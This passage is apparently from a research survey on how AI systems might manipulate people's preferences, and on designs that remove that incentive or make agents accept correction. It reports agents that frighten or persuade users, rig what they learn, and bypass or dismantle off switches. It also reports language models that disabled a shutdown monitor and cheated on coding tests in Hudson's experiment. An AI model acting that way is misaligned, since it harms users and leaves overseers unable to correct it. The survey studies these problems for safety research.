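The natural-shifts objective changes which preferences are used to score the outcome, but it doesn't remove the indirect incentive. In the earlier example, the user rates a language lesson at 8 but keeps skipping it. If her values wouldn't have changed without the assistant, frightening her into attending still scores 72, against 50 for ordinary service, because she would still have rated the lesson at 8.

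Farquhar and colleagues remove this gain by also changing the outcome the agent is scored on. They divide the state of the world into a robust part, s, and a *delicate* part, z. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to damage on purpose. People's political views are an example, since it may be wrong for a designer to rank them at all. A share price can be another, because a trading program that profits by moving the price may be breaking the law.

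In the causal influence diagram for this problem, the agent's actions affect s and z, which affect each other and the reward. Farquhar and colleagues delete the arrows into z from the agent's actions and from s. Both deletions are needed because an agent that can't act on a person's mind directly could still influence it through her surroundings.

With those arrows gone, no path leads from the action through z to the reward. The agent's *path-specific objective* is then, apart from a constant:

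the utility of taking action a, with z developing as it would have under a default action ā

Suppose the delicate state includes the language student's fears as well as her values. In the world used for scoring, the fright has no effect on her, so she keeps skipping the lesson. Frightening her scores 0 on the first day and 5 on each of the other nine, for a total of 45. Ordinary service scores 50, so the AI no longer has an indirect incentive to frighten her. It would still have that incentive if the designer had left her fears out of the delicate state.

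Designers first forecast how z would develop under the default. They then simulate the agent's action with z following that forecast, and train the agent on the simulated score. The most principled forecast comes from simulating a trusted default policy. If that is impossible, designers can use a rule for how z usually changes, or hold z at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues point out that current-reward-function optimisation and the recommender scored by predicted clicks both hold z at its present value.

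The forecast of how people's preferences would change without the agent must not depend on anything the agent does. If designers base the forecast on observations of people who don't use the system, and those people talk to its users, the agent's actions affect the forecast, which can bring back the incentive to manipulate preferences.

In principle, this objective avoids averaging over the different people a user might naturally have become, because it uses the preferences this particular user would have developed given the same chance events. But no experiment can show the same person both with and without the agent's action. Beyond a single step, experiments can't identify these effects at all, so designers need a simulator they trust or further assumptions.

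### Why accidents remain

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to get an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the designers choose the person's position as z and hold it at its present value, the agent can't gain by pushing the person, so it takes the long route.

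Now suppose the agent makes a random move 10 percent of the time. It sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, then takes the short way because the path is clear. Its average reward rises from 1 to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues think designers often want this, because the agent responds to the world as it finds it. But the agent also has no reason to step carefully around the person, because removing the gain from a push doesn't add a penalty for one.

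The remaining drift in the recommender simulation described earlier was also accidental, but more systematic. The system periodically copied its best-scoring recommenders over its worst, which favoured those that had made their users more predictable. The path-specific version removed that advantage by calculating scores from forecast preferences instead of users' actual ones. But a recommender that predicts well still keeps showing each user the same topic, which strengthens the user's interest in that topic. One rival method, which moved recommenders between groups of users, reduced drift early in training but increased it later by making the recommenders more accurate.

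The method can make some accidents more likely, because the agent learns in a simulation where its actions don't affect people's minds. Suppose a delivery robot's designers put the fears of passers-by in the delicate state. The simulated crowd stays calm when the robot speeds through it, so the robot doesn't learn to slow down for a real crowd, where people may panic and hurt one another.

The method is therefore safe only where accidental influence rarely does harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. An unlucky series of undirected actions could damage anything that deliberate action can, so stability is a matter of degree and has to be judged from evidence. Farquhar and colleagues also regard choosing what to call delicate as a complicated ethical decision.

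### Forbidding every departure from natural change

To exclude side effects as well, a designer could forbid influence outright. Carroll and colleagues' constrained objective maximises live evaluation, but only over policies that satisfy:

P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π) = P(θ_0, …, θ_H−1 | π_noop)

Each way the person's values could develop must be exactly as likely as it would be if the AI did nothing. The AI may then satisfy the values she has at each moment, because it can no longer make her easier to please overall.

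Taken literally, the condition forbids almost everything an AI could do. Cognitive states include beliefs and moods, so even a weather forecast violates it if the user wouldn't have heard the forecast elsewhere. Good service also violates it if the user ends up fonder of the product than they would have been without the AI. A designer could ignore small changes, or count only changes in deep values, but would then have to define "small" or "deep".

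The rule also has a gap, because it constrains only probabilities, not what happens in each case. Suppose a woman would have an even chance of becoming a vegetarian next year without the AI, and meat has an even chance of becoming scarce. The AI could talk her into vegetarianism whenever meat is scarce and out of it whenever meat is plentiful. Her overall chance of becoming a vegetarian would still be one half, so the AI would obey the rule while deciding her diet every time. Live evaluation rewards this, since she always wants what is available. Armstrong's equation for value learning had a similar gap because it fixed only an average.

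### Asking every self the AI could produce

ParetoUD allows influence, on the condition that nobody the person could become would object. Carroll and colleagues call a policy π *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total as scored by the reward function for θ, and a state is reachable if some policy of the AI could bring it about. From the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one self and at least as good for all the rest. The idea resembles a condition in game theory, that a deal should leave no participant wishing to withdraw.

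ParetoUD can recommend action. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could encourage either. Whichever career Taylor took up, Taylor would then prefer it to the other, but would still agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore allows the AI to push Taylor toward either career, without choosing between them.

Such agreement is rare in Carroll and colleagues' other examples. These are the best policies under each objective:

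| Example | Natural shifts | No departure from natural change | ParetoUD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob, in his natural state | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Derek, who would hate being a poet | Encourages him | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| The clickbait reader | Serves clickbait | Serves the default news | Serves the default news |
| The tired client of a personal trainer | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
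| Charlie, who drinks too little water | Frightens him | Does nothing | Frightens him |

In the clickbait example, serving ordinary news counts as inaction. The constrained objective therefore chooses inaction in all five cases, and ParetoUD in four.

ParetoUD chooses inaction so often because every self has a veto, including selves that only the AI could produce. An AI that can persuade people of more things has more selves to satisfy. If it could turn a patient into a fanatic who thinks medicine is evil, that fanatic is one of the patient's reachable selves, and she rates delivering medicine below inaction. ParetoUD then forbids the AI from delivering the medicine, even though the AI had no plan to make her a fanatic. Excluding such selves would solve this, but it requires deciding in advance which changes are legitimate, which ParetoUD was meant to avoid.

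The one case where ParetoUD acts is not reassuring, because the AI's warnings leave Charlie anxious. Anxious Charlie still approves, since he too would rather drink two units of water than one. Each self rates only how much Charlie drinks, so none can object to his having become anxious.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their rule is conservative. They suggest that if a system can do nothing that all of a person's selves would welcome, its designers should ask whether to build it.

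### Preferences about preferences

People often have preferences about how their own preferences change. A user might be glad if an assistant taught her to enjoy music but resent it if the assistant made her fond of a cheap product. These preferences distinguish the two cases, which Hibbard's filter and the test of later endorsement both failed to do.

Kanwal and Tran call these *meta-preferences* and use them as the basis for the limits on an AI's policies described earlier. Those limits don't include an inaction policy, so a designer doesn't have to measure the AI's influence against a world without it.

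The model separates a person's beliefs from her preferences, and the AI's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how a screen presents the options. We can then ask whether a change in the person came from what the AI learned to do or from choices its designers made.

The inner-coherence limit compares the layers of a person's preferences, from short-term wants to values, at each step. If each layer would choose among actions with certain probabilities, the disagreement D_coh measures how far apart those probabilities are. The AI must keep the discounted total below a tolerance ε:

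Σ γ^t · D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε

Kanwal and Tran give the example of a person who works to support a family but whose long hours begin to harm it. An AI could reduce the conflict by helping the person work shorter hours.

The AI could also reduce the conflict by making the person care less about the family, and the formula would score that just as highly. Another problem is that some conflict is worth having. Someone who is starting to doubt whether to eat meat may feel torn for months, and an AI near its limit would have a reason to keep her away from whatever prompted the doubt.

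Kanwal and Tran think people want inner coherence and later endorsement for themselves. A designer could instead ask each user how she wants her preferences to change, and let one person welcome persuasion about exercise while another forbids it. But an AI could influence these meta-preferences too. It could first persuade a user to welcome more persuasion, and then obey her new limits. To prevent that, the designer needs a reference point for the meta-preferences, and must again choose between their starting, current and natural values.

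### What "doing nothing" means for an AI in daily use

For a new assistant, inaction can mean that nobody switches it on. But a website has to show its visitors something, so the designer must choose what to show by default. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues choose ordinary news because a site that ranked items by readers' votes would probably show it, and they call this choice "somewhat arbitrary". If they had chosen clickbait, the reader would have lost trust in the site under the default, and the rule against departing from the default would have required the AI to make her lose that trust.

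ParetoUD depends just as heavily on the default. In the original ten-day example, the user's starting self scores ordinary service at 50 and persuasion at 18, while her persuaded self scores them at 20 and 81. If inaction means that ordinary service continues, the starting self vetoes persuasion. If it means that the assistant switches off and she gets nothing, both selves score inaction at 0, so neither vetoes persuasion. Persuasion also passes the efficiency test, because the persuaded self prefers it to ordinary service.

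This problem gets worse over years of use. Someone who relies on an assistant to pay her bills and remember her medicine would be in trouble if it stopped tomorrow. The more she depends on it, the lower inaction scores, and the more the assistant can do to her and still score higher than inaction.

Designers also have to choose when the baseline starts. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that earlier recommenders had already influenced the users in any real dataset, perhaps pushing some to extremes. Forecasting from today's preferences would make those extremes part of the neutral baseline. They therefore use a second network to estimate a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a third to predict how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. But the data begin when she joins the platform, and other systems may have influenced her before then.

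Researchers can sometimes observe inaction directly. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study before the 2018 US election in which people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater wellbeing. This is evidence of how the platform was affecting them. It also shows that the baseline can be better in some ways and worse in others, since these people were calmer but probably less informed. But the study measured a few people leaving a platform that everyone around them still used, so it provides little evidence about a society that never had it.

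Carroll and colleagues concede that inaction is hard to define in practice, but still find it useful for analysis. They argue that designers should be most cautious about influence where inaction is hardest to define.

### When advertisers or other AIs cause the natural change

In these definitions, "natural" means only that this particular AI didn't cause the change. Carroll and colleagues list marketing, political campaigns, therapy, education and government nudging as established ways to influence people, and all of them continue when the AI does nothing.

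Suppose that, without the assistant, advertisements would persuade the ten-day user by day three to rate the cheap product at 9 a day and her usual service at 2. The assistant blocks the advertisements, so her taste never changes. Judged by the taste she would have had without the assistant, keeping her usual service scores 10 for the first two days and 16 for the other eight, a total of 26, while switching her to the cheap product on day three scores 82. The assistant therefore switches her, although she never saw the advertisements and still prefers her usual service. The rule against departures is no better, because it forbids the assistant to block the advertisements.

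This approach can also miss influence when several AIs affect the same person. Suppose Bob uses two news apps, and either alone is enough to keep him a conspiracy theorist, though he would recover if both stopped. For each app, inaction means that it stops while the other continues, which leaves Bob unchanged. By Carroll and colleagues' definition, then, neither app influences him. Each can satisfy the rule against departures, and each scores well under the natural-shifts objective by supplying more conspiracy content, because Bob would want that content even without that app.

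A designer could define inaction as a world in which every AI does nothing, and could also remove advertisers from that world. The user's parents, teachers and friends would presumably stay, although they influence her too. The designer would then have to decide which influences on her are legitimate and predict her values in a world that may never have existed in her lifetime.

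## Learning preferences in a way the AI cannot influence

Many designers expect an AI to start out unsure of what people want and to learn it while acting. The AI can then gain by steering what it learns, as in Armstrong's cake-or-death example. It could, for instance, ask leading questions. One remedy is to have the AI learn about a fact that its actions can't change.

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

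*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with the example of a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer becomes the child's reward function. Banking is easier to succeed in, so the banker function R_B gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function R_D gives a reward of 1.

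A *learning process* is a rule P(R | h), which gives the probability of each candidate reward function R after each complete history h. An agent that learns in this way values a policy π at:

Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R(h)

The history h determines both what happened and which function scores it, so the agent can raise the total by influencing either.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under either reward function.

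| Choice | Scored as a banker | Scored as a doctor | Function the child ends up with | Score the child expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever career is right, but the child asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this *sacrificing reward with certainty*. The child knows both answers in advance, so the choice isn't a mistake about the facts.

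A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with doesn't depend on its policy. From any point in the interaction,

Σ_h P(h | π) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

must be the same for every π. Otherwise the process is *riggable*. The child's process is riggable because the average is R_B if the child asks the mother and R_D if the child asks the father.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty. They also prove that, for every riggable process, swapping in certain other candidate reward functions would make the best policy do so. A riggable process may therefore work well with one set of reward functions and fail badly with another.

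### Why unriggable is not enough

Unriggability is close to the condition Armstrong proposed in his cake-or-death paper, and it has a similar gap because it fixes only an average. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent plays in a chess game. The agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins, but before the toss it can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, white and black are equally likely to be the rewarded side, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

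An *uninfluenceable* process rules this out by making the reward function depend only on the environment. The history is then merely evidence about which environment the agent is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here μ is a possible environment, and P(R | μ) is fixed in advance. If the child's parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable, because the child's choice of whom to ask determines the career when the parents would disagree.

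Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one that leads to the same best behaviour, if they can enlarge the set of possible environments and choose new reward functions for them. For the independent parents, the construction assigns 1.5 × R_B − 0.5 × R_D to the case where both would say "banker", and an equal mixture of R_B and R_D to the cases where they would disagree. These reward functions give the correct averages, although neither parent ever recommended such combinations.

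The converse applies to the chess agent too, so some uninfluenceable process would also lead an agent to lose on purpose. Designers therefore need to choose the right fact for the AI to learn about, as well as make sure the AI can't change it.

### Learning what someone would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour. The agent can put its own function in the envelope. If it is instead told to maximise the function that would have been there had nobody switched it on, changing the contents gains it nothing.

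In general, the designer picks a fixed policy π₀ and defines:

P(R | μ) = Σ_h P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h)

The agent learns what the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed π₀. Unlike the inaction baseline, π₀ can include useful steps, such as asking the user a neutral question. If the ten-day assistant persuades its user to praise the cheap product, her praise is not evidence of how she would have answered the neutral question.

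Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world containing money, worth 10 to a banker, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each move carried a penalty of 0.1. The father stood closer to the agent than the mother did. The counterfactual agent treated the mother's answer as correct because its fixed policy was to walk to her. The researchers scored both agents by her answer.

| What the agents know | Standard agent | True reward | Counterfactual agent | True reward |
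|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker", the father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Each answer is equally likely, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys her | 5.0 |

In the top and middle rows, the standard agent already knows what answer it would hear. It makes a trip to hear the answer anyway in the top row, but avoids hearing it in the middle row because staying officially undecided lets it count half of the banker's 10. The bottom row is weaker evidence, since the standard agent does badly there only because the researchers chose to treat the mother's answer as correct.

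The agents in this test knew how likely each answer was, but a real designer would have to estimate what people would have said. Suppose a company asks 25 similar users the neutral question, and 60 percent choose the new service. The 95 percent margin of error is about 19 percentage points, so the company can't be confident that most users prefer it. Collecting more data after launch may not help, because by then the assistant has influenced the users, and using their answers could bring back the incentive to manipulate them.

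The designer also has to define "asking" and "user" precisely enough for a machine to apply. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designer has to settle a lot in advance.

### Assistance games

Another approach treats the person's values themselves as the hidden fact. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both receive the same reward:

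R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and robot's actions, and θ is a parameter that describes what the human wants. θ is drawn once, before anyone acts, and only the human sees it. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that there is a best pair of policies in which the robot's choices depend only on the current state and its beliefs about θ, and the human's choices depend only on those and θ itself.

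In theory, this removes the direct incentive to manipulate. If the ten-day user's rating of the cheap product is 2 under θ, persuading her to praise it does not change that rating. The assistant knows that it caused the praise, so it should learn nothing about θ from what she says. Persuasion is still worth 18, compared with 50 for ordinary service.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that an assistance game can also give a robot a reason to let people stop it. Suppose a robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its plan being worth +10 and 0.4 to its being worth −10. Going ahead has an expected value of 2. Waiting for a human who always approves good plans and stops bad ones raises that to 6. But if the robot expects the human to judge wrongly 45 percent of the time, waiting is worth only 1.5, and the robot does better by bypassing her.

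Whether an assistance-game agent defers to a human depends on its model of her. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions under which such an agent shuts down when it should. Two of them are that the human never asks for a needless shutdown and that the agent knows what she has observed. An agent that doesn't know about a danger she has seen may think her request is a mistake.

### Linking behaviour to preferences

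The robot never sees θ, so it needs a rule that links what people do to what they want. In one of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52. If the human considers only her own output, she makes two paperclips. A robot that starts by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely then estimates θ at 0.75 on average, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 but shows the robot that she cares about both. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50. This works only if the robot interprets her choice as she intends.

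Everitt and colleagues call this approach *direct learning* and compare it with *counterfactual reward*, in which the agent maximises the reward function people would have given it if it had followed a fixed safe policy. They show that under either method, the agent can have a reason to influence what people tell it only to make that information more revealing. This assumes, among other things, that the information affects the world only through the agent's actions. That assumption fails if, for example, saying that she likes a service makes a user stick with it.

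Even seeking better information could be harmful, because an agent might forcibly interrogate someone about her preferences. Neither method removes indirect incentives, so an agent can still score well by frightening the language student into attending her lessons.

The designer needs different knowledge for each method. For direct learning, the designer has to specify the probability of each response given each θ, because the agent never observes θ and so can't check these probabilities against data. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual assumption that people act more or less rationally doesn't hold for responses the agent has tampered with.

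Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer service A or B, and she names her favourite 90 percent of the time when the assistant asks neutrally. When it asks a leading question, she says "A" 95 percent of the time if she prefers A and 90 percent if she prefers B. If she answers "A" to the leading question, the probability that she prefers A should rise only from 0.5 to 0.514. An assistant that treats the question as neutral would raise it to 0.9.

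That error creates an incentive to manipulate only if the assistant can foresee it. If the assistant predicts her answers with the same faulty rule, it expects the leading question to favour A no more than the neutral one does. But a designer might pair the faulty rule with an accurate, separately trained predictor. The assistant would then expect the leading question to raise its average probability for A from 0.5 to 0.84, so the process would be riggable.

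Counterfactual reward doesn't need a rule linking responses to θ, because the agent can learn from experience what leads people to make corrections. This works if corrections have the same causes in the real world as in the imagined one. But the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the safe policy, such as a user telling it never to repeat something alarming it did. A direct-learning agent can also ignore a correction that it wrongly judges uninformative.

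Everitt and colleagues suggest combining either method with an agent that plans as if its current objective will never change. This agent wouldn't resist changes to its learning process, so people could replace that process if it started to ignore them.

Direct learning also assumes that there is a θ to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If some of her values can't be compared, there may be no true function to estimate. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) show that a person who has to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently each time, and so look irrational to an AI. An AI that thinks a person is irrational has less reason to defer to her, as the off-switch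 example shows. The paper proposes letting people say that two options are incomparable.

### When the preferences move

People's preferences change, and an assistant that assumes they don't will be slow to notice. Suppose it thinks that a user picks her favourite of two services 80 percent of the time. After she picks one service ten times, the assistant puts the odds that it is her favourite at about a million to one. If her taste then changes, she has to pick the other service ten times before the assistant thinks the two are equally likely to be her favourite.

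Recent assistance games are far larger but still hold the reward parameter fixed. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scales the approach to about 10^400 possible reward parameters. Its simulated human acts only on the current state and her reward parameter, so unless the state records that somebody persuaded her to want the product, the assistant can't distinguish her from a person who wanted it all along.

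In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the human's preference change every round. If the sequence of preferences is fixed before play, they can guarantee that the human and assistant learn to earn, on average, at least about 63 percent of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned.

They also prove that such guarantees fail if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. Suppose there are three possible preferences but the human has only two signals to choose from, and the human and assistant score 1 when the assistant identifies the preference and 0 otherwise. In hindsight, some pair of policies would have earned at least two-thirds of a point per round. The adversary can hold the human and assistant to half a point on average, so they fall short of that pair of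 policies by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play.

That result concerns the worst case, where something chooses preferences to cause misunderstandings. An AI that could influence preferences would instead choose ones that are easy to satisfy, to raise its score. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use live evaluation, scoring each round by the preference in force in that round. This is harmless in their main setting only because the assistant cannot change the sequence of preferences. If it could, persuading the ten-day user would again score 81 against 50. A designer could define θ as the user's starting taste, or as the taste she would have developed without the AI, but would face the problems of those reference points.

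### Compensation

*Indifference methods* let an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence it. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert to people old enough to drink, and later works at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and a guest looks the right age two-thirds of the time. At the door, the robot loses 1 point for asking for identification and 1 point if a human check finds a mistake. These checks happen 1 percent of the time. At the bar, it earns 1 point for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 point for serving someone without.

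If the robot gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough, it expects about 0.50 per guest. It expects 0.99 if it gives one to everybody, so it does.

One remedy rewards the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had always checked identification. Another makes it act as though a human will check every guest. A third uses compensation, as in Armstrong's earlier method for value changes. When the robot moves from the door to the bar, it receives a correction that cancels its expected reward at the bar. Its choice at the door then depends only on the door penalties, which average 1/300 for judging by appearance and 1/200 for giving everyone a wristband, so it judges by appearance. Once at the bar, it still serves people with wristbands.

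As before, full compensation makes the agent indifferent to the change, so the robot would have no reason to warn anyone about a software fault that was about to make it serve children. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the robot would neither gain nor lose by deleting the correction. They suggest cancelling slightly less than the full bar earnings, which should make the correction more stable.

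Small gains or losses can also decide what an indifferent agent does. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) considers a robot that receives as much reward for shutting down as it would have expected from continuing. The robot lets people switch it off if avoiding the off switch would slightly reduce its reward, but it avoids the switch if it can put the switch's parts to slightly better use.

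Carey also shows how much damage a mistake in an assistance-game robot's reward function can do. A risky action is worth 2 or −50, depending on θ, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases, a sign error makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action regardless of its beliefs about θ or what the human tells it. Half of those cases end in −50, which contributes −2.5 to the game's average payoff and makes that average negative. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it. If designers hard-code obedience and the robot can't avoid the switch, the human can get an average payoff of 0.9.

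### Goals that accept correction

More recent work tries to make an agent accept correction even when its goal is wrong. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, first lets the agent refuse any update without losing reward, so that it has no reason to give up reward to avoid updates in other ways. The agent's new reward for an action is the total reward it would expect under its original goal if it refused updates, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses and doesn't plan for later rewards.

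Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching a target, but has a 50% chance of receiving a shutdown request on the way. Disabling the shutdown signal first reduces its reward by 1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there and refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there and accept requests | 5 | 10 + δ |
| Disable the signal first and accept requests | 9 | 9 + δ |

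The robot does best under the original goal if it refuses to shut down, but under the transformed goal it does best by going straight there and shutting down if asked. It also gains nothing by provoking a shutdown request. Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that doesn't value the agent's own goal for its own sake.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would shut them down if it detected them planning to cheat. When their instructions said only to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. When the instructions described the transformed goal, they disabled it 1 percent of the time. They still cheated in about 92 percent of cases, because the method doesn't change the original aim. Hudson changed only the prompts,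 so the experiment doesn't show what training on such a goal would do.

The method shares a weakness with compensation. If dismantling the off switch happens to help with the original goal, an agent with the transformed goal also has a reason to dismantle it. Hudson therefore says designers should make sure that disrupting the update system always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off.

An AI that accepts updates can still have an incentive to change people's values. If the ten-day assistant's original goal uses live evaluation, the transformed version still favours persuasion. The assistant would accept a correction from its user, but it might already have persuaded her that nothing needed correcting.

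## Defining the goal by what a past person would say after reflection

When an AI asks a person a neutral question, or only imagines asking it, the answer is limited by what the person knows and has thought through so far. If a user doesn't know that her usual brand contains lead, she will ask for that brand. Several proposals therefore define the goal by what people, as they were before the AI acted, would conclude if they knew more and had longer to think.

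### Coherent extrapolated volition

The earliest of these is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay from the Singularity Institute. It describes a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's *volition* is box B, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) applies this idea to everyone alive. The AI models each person's mind, predicts how it would develop under certain improvements, and acts where the results agree. Yudkowsky gives the definition "in poetic terms" and then explains it phrase by phrase:

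1. *Knew more.* Each person has the relevant facts, such as where the diamond is.
2. *Thought faster.* Each person has more time or a better brain. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way after another week's thought.
3. *Were more the people we wished we were.* Fred decides to kill a man called Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition leaves it out.
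4. *Had grown up farther together.* People influence one another as they develop, so the prediction includes their dealings with each other.
5. *Converges* and *coheres*. The AI acts only where it can predict the outcome and people's volitions broadly agree.
6. *Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish.* People's views about how to extrapolate them also count, and can lead the AI to replace the whole procedure.

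The wiki entry *normative extrapolated volition* gives a milder version of Fred's case. A man campaigns to outlaw green shoes and thinks his motives are good. If he could read a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and might drop the campaign.

Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolation is. *Muddle* is how much a person contradicts himself, as when he would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the conclusion to the person as he is now. A strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

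As people's extrapolated future selves grow more distant from who they are today, the AI should lose confidence in instructions to "do this" faster than in instructions like "don't do that". Suppose those distant selves would probably attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying today's cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with cheesecake. If the extrapolation is too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

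The designers in this scheme specify a starting procedure rather than an answer. This procedure, which Yudkowsky calls the *initial dynamic*, is first used to work out what people would want to replace it with. That might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, or no AI of this kind. Yudkowsky expects that if he wrote a list of ten inalienable rights himself, he would get at least three wrong.

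The reference point is the people alive when the AI starts, extrapolated forward, but the 2004 text doesn't completely fix it. Yudkowsky expects the result to change as people make decisions that nobody can yet predict, and he wants the AI to leave options open until they do. An AI that kept updating its extrapolation on those decisions could gain by steering them. The extrapolation also takes into account what people will later value, which depends partly on what the AI does. Yudkowsky mentions this circularity and says he is still working on it.

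A designer could close the gap by extrapolating only from a record of people's minds made before the launch. Nothing the AI then did to living people would change the record or the result of extrapolating from it. But CEV never got far enough for anyone to have to make that choice. The essay describes an aim without a method, Yudkowsky revised part of it within two days, and he warned that he might scrap the idea the following year. As of 2026, no program exists that would carry out CEV.

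### A simulated person who writes the utility function

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make an idea of this kind mathematically precise. *Indirect normativity* is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find its goal instead of the goal itself. The definition works roughly like this:

1. Researchers record what one person perceives and does over some period.
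2. The simplest program that fits the record becomes the model of that person.
3. The model lives in a hypothetical world with enormous computing power and as much time as she needs. She can study, build tools, or create simulated colleagues.
4. The AI's utility function is whatever she finally outputs.

The definition uses the person as she was when the recording was made. If the AI persuades the living person to love the cheap product, her new opinion is not part of the definition. Hibbard's model humans visit each future and rate it, whereas this simulated person writes one rule for all futures.

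Christiano claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal to meet a "not terrible" bar, meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI.

The AI might still influence the answer if the simulated person uses her powerful computer to predict the AI that will act on her conclusions. If she expects that AI to do badly with a demanding goal, she might output an easier one. The way the AI makes decisions would then affect its goal, even though it never interacted with her. The obvious precaution is for her to take no input from the AI and avoid simulating it, at least until she understands how to do so safely.

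### Acting on an estimate of the answer

No computer could run this definition to the end. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but infeasible to count. The goal might still be usable if its result can be estimated, as the number of primes can. A standard theorem implies that about one in every 8.8 × 10^29 numbers below that limit is prime, so a mathematician can estimate the total very well without counting.

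An AI could treat its utility function in the same way. It can assign probabilities to how the simulated person's thousand years of reflection would end, without running the simulation, and maximise expected utility. Suppose it thinks there is a 70 percent chance that she would value an irreversible plan at 10 and a 30 percent chance that she would value it at −20. The plan's expected utility is 1. If a reversible plan is worth 6 in either case, the AI chooses the reversible plan and can keep studying what she would value.

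Christiano hoped that people can already say something about what such a person would conclude, and that an AI as capable as people could therefore do so too. It could look for evidence by reading books, watching people or asking them. People's opinions would be evidence about the answer but would not determine it, so bribing them would only make that evidence less reliable. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the process is uninfluenceable because the simulated person's output is a fixed mathematical fact.

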